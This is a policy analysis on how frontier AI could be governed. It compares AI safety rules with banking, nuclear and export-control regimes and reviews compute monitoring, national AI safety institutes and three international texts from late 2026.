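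The main objection to voluntary rules is that companies can change them at will, as several did when they loosened their safety frameworks, citing their competitors. A law that binds every developer in a market makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks, since the American public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

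Self-regulation can be enforceable if the law backs it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for that authority, but federal law requires most of them to belong to it, a government regulator supervises it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body without similar legal support could lose any member that disliked its test results.

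A binding rule can still be weak. California requires a company to follow a framework that the company wrote itself, so the company keeps control of the standard. Under the EU system, a company that wants the benefits of the Code has to accept a text it cannot rewrite alone, and a regulator can check whether it has complied. Microsoft proposes that legislators also decide in advance when a government may demand more testing, set conditions on a model's release or restrict access to computing power. If such rules had existed in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to show which condition Fable 5 had failed, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

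## How far do the three regimes' lessons carry over to AI?

A government can set conditions for AI models in advance only if someone can tell whether a company has met them. Bank supervisors can read a capital ratio from a bank's accounts and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has an agreed measure of safe AI development. AI also differs from the older regimes in who supervises it, how fast it changes and which countries have to agree. These differences weaken the lesson about peer review most, because reviewers need something to measure. The lesson about market access applies better, since developers still need chips and customers.

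### What can an inspector count?

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a measurable material like uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons regulators like it: large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, governments can restrict chip sales, and the number of calculations roughly indicates what a model can do.

The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and none of them has an independent way to check them. A developer could also stay under a limit by splitting a training run between several providers, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

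Limits on computing power go out of date faster than limits on plutonium. Two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were fifty years ago, but the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training run grows 64-fold in three years, so a limit that at first covered only the leading model would come to cover many ordinary ones.

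The size of a training run does not show how carefully the developer handled the model. In the older regimes, governments and companies did worst on the parts that required judgement, and most of AI safety also requires judgement.

Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, while AI companies decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would start by having government agencies and national laboratories publish hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control.

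Six months looks optimistic. A nuclear category can start from the amount and type of material, but the results of testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon depend on who runs the tests, with what tools and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, described the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

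Better tools for monitoring AI development may become available. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, and a few are ready now, such as checking cloud providers' billing records. Software has distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who is trying to hide its training. An international agreement would need stronger tools, such as tamper-proof chips that count their own calculations. By one estimate that Ansari cites, these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began today, inspectors could have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to require these counters.

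### Who would enforce the guidance?

When the Basel Committee wrote its accord, bank supervisors could put the new standard into rules they already enforced. Nuclear regulators could do the same with the IAEA's recommendations. In AI, guidance mostly came before anyone had the power to enforce it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, tests frontier models and has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British system, including the absence of any definition of acceptable risk, any duty on developers to report incidents and any power to stop a release.

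Legislation could fill most of these gaps, but the committee points out that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Governments can still set terms for foreign firms that want to sell in their market, as bank supervisors do and as the EU now does for AI developers.

The lack of supervisors is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of a reliable test of safety. A parliament can create a regulator in a year or two if it wants one, but the regulator would need such a test, which a parliament cannot create by passing a law.

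### Keeping up with the models

The older regimes revised their texts slowly. The current IAEA recommendations date from 2011, and the United States took nearly eight years to turn Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software into an American rule. Delay did limited harm in fields where the technology was not getting easier to produce each year, such as plutonium production.

Dangerous AI abilities become easier to get over time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a leading company that restricts a new hacking ability may delay its spread by about half a year.

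Guidance takes longer than that to write. The advice that 18 countries endorsed in November 2023 did not become a European standard until December 2025.

Some guidance goes out of date faster than the rest, though. Advice to require two people for access to model weights, or to keep encryption keys in a separate device, will still make sense for next year's models, but a list of dangerous abilities or a threshold measured in calculations may not. The older regimes had a similar split. The Basel Committee has repeatedly revised its risk weights but kept the 8 per cent capital minimum from 1988. Governments that want AI guidance to last should probably put the durable parts in law and leave the tests to a body that can change them quickly.

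### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Scholars have argued about the comparison with nuclear technology more than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. These scholars agree that the two technologies differ in several ways. Software is intangible, AI develops faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. Hiroshima also showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while experts and governments still disagree about the risks of AI.

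Many of the works discuss an "IAEA for AI". Critics reply that the IAEA has trouble enforcing its rules and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz reports a more hopeful view from Baker, who thinks inspectors could verify an AI agreement if they concentrated on chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips but admit that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. And once someone releases a model's weights, others can run the model without repeating the training, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

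Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it does not fit, because it gives researchers theories of deterrence and arms control, offers cautionary examples of failed designs, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a way to think. But a government that wants to know whether a particular design will work needs a closer match, and nuclear history offers only one case.

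AI guidance is also much closer to the IAEA's voluntary recommendations than to its binding safeguards inspections, and the recommendations have the weaker record.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, Wassenaar, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Its main conclusion is that agreements need verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and from 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union breached it with a secret weapons programme that had more than 50,000 staff. Defectors eventually exposed the programme.

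The conclusion is right but incomplete, because the cases also show how little inspection can do by itself. Iran was under IAEA inspection when it began a secret nuclear programme, which an opposition group revealed in 2002. Inspectors later confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States still left the deal in 2018. Neither the IAEA nor the chemical weapons body can impose sanctions beyond suspending a member's rights, so serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has protected Syria. In the adoption condition, inspectors raise p, but somebody else has to supply L.

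The work Hatz found most optimistic deals with safety regulation within one country, where a regulator can supply both. It draws on nuclear power and aviation, and it fits the record of INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, which worked alongside a federal regulator.

### Few leaders and two rivals

A small group can agree quickly. The Basel accord began with a draft by two countries, and six company heads were enough for the Joint Commitment with the White House. But each member's refusal matters more in a small group. If a minor financial centre ignores Basel, the effect on the world's banks is slight, but an AI agreement without Google leaves out one of the three highest-graded developers in the Future of Life Institute's index.

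Governments face the same problem, and the comparison with Basel is weakest here. In 1987 the United States and Britain were allies whose banks wanted much the same thing. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals, and each doubts that the other would keep a promise to hold back. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the whole frontier, because those tools do not exist.

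Early nuclear diplomacy suggests that a proposal will fail if a rival sees it as a way to preserve one country's dominance. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. As Hatz reports, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. By that reasoning, China is unlikely to accept rules that would lock in an American lead, but it might accept rules against dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists stealing a model.

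Wasil and colleagues see two ways to include both powers. A treaty between the two could borrow from START, under which each side inspected the other's missiles. A two-party treaty would avoid deadlock like that which Russia has caused in Wassenaar, but such treaties are fragile. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. The other option is a wider body that gives leading countries extra weight, as the IAEA does by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

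The United States once won Chinese promises on missile and nuclear exports by offering market access. It has less to offer now that Chinese open models are only months behind American ones. Advanced chips are the main exception, but current US export controls aim to keep them from China, which leaves little room to trade them for better safety practices.

### Three texts from late 2026

Governments produced three new texts in the autumn of 2026. None creates legal duties, and only the Paris Declaration has both states and companies as signatories.

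The earliest came from Norway, Finland, 18 other countries and the European Commission on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution. That institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a threshold. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

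On 12 October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out a plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Its reason for the plan is that AI has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that some dangers now appear while a company is still developing a model.

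Nine governments and nine companies signed the third text on 9 November. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about incidents, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, along with four that had made no promises in Seoul: Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia.

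The three texts compare as follows on the features that mattered in the older regimes:

| | Call for Control | British plan | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None yet, though a future body might verify | None | No review of governments; outside evaluators for models "where appropriate" |
| Market access linkage | None | None | None |
| Domestic transposition | Wants mandatory testing, with no deadline for laws | May feed into formal standards later | Signatories follow standards that national authorities set or recognise |
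| Checkable wording | Very little | Depends on the practices still to come | Some, mainly on publishing test results |

The Call's wording leaves much open. It asks companies to develop protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but does not make clear who would require it. It also asks that evaluators have "sufficient access". One company might give them two days with the public version of a model, another might give them two months with its internal systems, and both could claim to have done enough.

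The Paris Declaration is more specific in places. Developers commit to having ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Anyone can check whether those findings appear, although the companies will presumably decide what counts as sensitive.

The promise on outside testing is much looser. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing could argue that it is following its existing practice.

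The most useful clause may be the one that commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Its force will vary by country. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already provides such standards through its Code of Practice. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, so the clause has much less force there.

The declaration also sets no dates. Without a deadline like the one in Seoul, it will be hard to tell whether a Paris signatory is late.

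Of the 20 companies that had signed in Seoul, 15 did not sign in Paris. The 15 included Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers. Neither the United States nor China signed. Only five countries signed both the Call at its launch and the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

Most of the governments behind these texts are customers for frontier AI, and few have a leading developer at home. They may still have influence, because many developers want to sell in Europe, Japan and Canada, just as foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London. If these governments bought AI only from companies that met a common standard, they would tie market access to meeting that standard, which none of the three texts does.

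### Could the AI institutes act as peer reviewers?

The Paris Declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members also discussed unsolved problems in testing AI agents.

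So far the institutes mostly help one another. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information about frontier models, work together on testing methods and make staff exchanges possible, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Such cooperation can spread good methods, but it does not include checking whether either country makes its companies follow any guidance.

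Joint testing could become more like peer review. Several institutes would run the same tests on the same model, compare their results and publish a common finding. This would go further than the Basel reviews of national rules in one respect, because the institutes would examine the model itself.

The institutes would first have to find out how closely their results agree. Their network could adapt the Basel Committee's exercise, in which banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolio, by having ten institutes test the same model. Some of the groundwork exists, because several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. But if their results differed as widely as the banks' did, a company could quote the most favourable one.

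A finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. The British institute cannot block a release or fine anyone. The EU belongs to the network, and its AI Office can fine companies, so the office might use joint test results as evidence. Insurers and government buyers could use them too. If the results reach no one who can act on them, joint tests would probably just help those who already want to improve, as the IAEA's confidential missions do.

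Access is the larger problem. The British institute has had privileged access to new models before release only because companies agreed to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the frontier companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. That same week, 20 countries called for evaluators to have sufficient access. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

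Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access and help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify. Buyers could turn to certified firms, but those firms would also need a developer's permission to examine a model before release.

A shared right of access would be more secure, but the United States would have to agree to it. A country under Basel review does not help approve its own report. In AI, the government with the most influence over the leading Western developers can stop the other members from seeing a model at all. Britain and the United States were both members of the network when the White House made its request.
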